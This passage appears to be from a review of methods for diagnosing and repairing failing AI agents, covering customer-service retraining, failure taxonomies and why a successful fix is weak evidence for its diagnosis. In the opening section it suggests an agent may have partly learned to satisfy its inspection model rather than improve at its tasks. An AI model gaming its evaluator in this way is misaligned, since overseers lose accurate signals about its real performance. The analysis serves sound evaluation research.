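A production system for food-delivery customers has safeguards against misdiagnosis. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) warn in *CARE* that when one model both produces and evaluates its outputs, its errors can reinforce each other. Their system therefore uses a separate model to inspect the agent's conversations. Before any retraining, this second model also determines whether the fault lay in the agent's model, a tool, a written procedure or the surrounding software, since retraining won't repair a broken tool. In simulated tests, the business records show whether a refund went through, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

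Over five rounds of retraining, the share of conversations that failed inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The share of simulated tasks that the agent failed fell much less, from 7.0% to 5.9%. The larger improvement was on the measure closest to how the training cases were selected. The agent may therefore have partly learned to satisfy the inspection, although inspection may also catch faults that the simulation doesn't cover. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below the previous system's to 1.7 points above it, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

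### Do labels that match experts' lead to better fixes?

AdaMAST, whose labels matched experts' fairly well on broad areas of failure, has also been useful for improving agents. Cemri and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite an agent, using feedback on its failed runs. In one version the feedback was free text. In the other it consisted of AdaMAST's failure labels, quotations from the traces and patterns that recurred across problems. Both versions had the same starting agent and the same computing budget. These are the final agents' scores:

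| Benchmark | Test problems | Free-text feedback | Coded feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 655 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about texts) | 30 | 88.2% | 91.7% |

In another comparison, a coding agent attempted 50 tasks. It solved 25 without pausing to check its own work, 30 when it paused to reflect in free text, 34 when it checked its work against MAST's fixed list of failures, and 35 when it used the AdaMAST taxonomy. Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-task difference between the two taxonomies means very little.

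Coded feedback seems to help, but these results don't show that agreement with experts is why. Cemri and colleagues measured that agreement on TRAIL's traces, using a taxonomy built for those traces. The improvement tests used other taxonomies and traces, and never compared labels that matched experts well with labels that matched them badly. Unlike the free text, the coded feedback also included quoted evidence and combined patterns across problems. Either feature could have helped even if many of the labels were wrong.

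A third test suggests that the labels' accuracy sometimes hardly matters. A program had to choose the best of five attempts at each task. It picked a successful attempt for 73.0% of tasks with a taxonomy built for those tasks, 74.2% with one built for mathematics olympiad problems, and 73.0% with just 5 of the original taxonomy's 44 labels. The program could use general signs of trouble, such as the number of error messages, and these probably accounted for much of its success.

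Taxonomies from the wrong domain did slightly worse than the matched one when the labels went straight into the rewriting program. On MMLU-Pro, the average score was 37.8% with the matched taxonomy, and 33.3% and 35.6% with two taxonomies from other domains. With only 40 problems, these are differences of about two problems and one problem, respectively.

To test whether agreement with experts matters, researchers could run the same rewriting program with experts' labels, with a model's labels, and with labels shuffled at random between failed runs. If the shuffled labels worked as well as the experts', the benefit would have come from the labels' format rather than their content.

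### Why a successful fix is weak evidence for its diagnosis

An agent that succeeds after a fix might have succeeded on a second attempt without it. In the telecoms test, 12% of failures disappeared when the unchanged agent ran again. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) reports that in another customer-service test, a small agent succeeded half the time when it restarted from selected points in its failed conversations and repeated its original action. The paper cites Luan and colleagues (2026), who found that many apparent repairs succeed by chance.

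They therefore measure a repair's value as the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one. If the agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs with the repair and 5 of 10 without it, the estimated benefit is 10 percentage points, not 60. With so few runs, even that difference could easily be due to chance.

A fix can also work reliably without correcting the fault. In the vision study, the script had no test for a layer whose weights had the wrong sign, but all three models with this fault recovered after the script was applied. Other changes, such as recalculating the stored statistics, can compensate for most of the damage. An engineer who saw a model recover this way might conclude that the statistics had been wrong.

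A successful fix can also leave part of the problem undiscovered. Some vision models had both inverted colours and a faulty layer. On one type of model, undoing the inversion alone restored 92% to 94% of the lost score, so the model counted as repaired even though no run had found both faults.

The best repair also depends on which model carries it out. Liao and Liang collected failed runs of Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks described in text. For each run, they chose among possible repairs, each replacing a single action, by testing them with either the 7B model or the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Repairs chosen using the larger model's runs gave the 7B model a success rate 25 percentage points lower than repairs chosen using its own. Testing each repair 20 times with the larger model was no more useful than testing it twice with the 7B model.

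In one failed run, going to the fridge was the best repair for both models, but it helped the 7B model most at step 0 and the 14B model most at step 20. The timing differed because the 14B model already succeeded from step 0 without help. Engineers who assumed that the agent had gone wrong at the step where the repair helped most would diagnose the same run differently depending on which model they used.

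Retraining the agent can also make old test results unreliable. After one round of training, the new version of the 7B model was an even worse guide to repairs for the old version, with a loss of 55 to 60 points. The new version also no longer needed a repair at 73% to 82% of the places where the old version had needed one. The airline would have to test its fixes again after each round of retraining.

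Similarly, a failed fix is weak evidence against a diagnosis, because a change that does little on its own may still help when combined with another. In DAAF's training runs, replacing only the instruction prompt changed the outcome about 0.5% of the time. But when Yuan and colleagues added the prompt replacement to the repair DAAF had already chosen, recovery on the test tasks rose from 63% to 82%.

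How a fix is applied matters too. In CARE, one way of training on verified repairs taught the agent to hand customers over to staff immediately, and the agent passed only 15.1% of simulated tasks. With the method the researchers adopted, it passed 94.1%.

A fix gives better evidence about a diagnosis when the diagnosis predicts which cases the fix should help. If the airline's agent opens the wrong fare rules because customers have two bookings, correcting the lookup should reduce refund errors for those customers and make little difference for customers with one. If errors fall equally in both groups, something else about the change probably helped.

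### Can a fix work without a correct diagnosis?

An engineer could reasonably say that customers care whether the agent works, not whether anyone understands why it failed. Some evidence supports this. In the vision study, retraining all the weights recovered 61% to 89% of the score one model had lost to faults that the original repair scripts didn't cover, without identifying any of them.

Much of DAAF's success may also come from one generally useful change. In training, replacing the support procedure on its own changed the outcome 52% of the time, while each of the other four replacements did so at most 1.3% of the time. The follow-up test with the instruction prompt assumed DAAF had already replaced the support procedure, which suggests this was its usual choice. A rule that always replaced the procedure, without reading the trace, might do nearly as well.

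Diagnosis matters least when there are only a few possible fixes and engineers can test each one repeatedly, on working cases as well as failures, with a reliable check of the outcome. They can then use the results to choose a fix. But the list has to contain one that works, and a preset list can do badly on new faults. The vision script, which used such a list, repaired only 4 of 15.

Testing every fix is also impractical for rare failures. Suppose the airline's agent skips the identity check in 0.1% of all conversations, and a fix would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the airline would need about 47,000 conversations with the fix and another 47,000 without it. If a correct diagnosis showed that the failure happens mainly with rushed customers, at a rate of 1%, the airline could test the fix on those customers alone and would need only about 4,700 conversations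 in each group.
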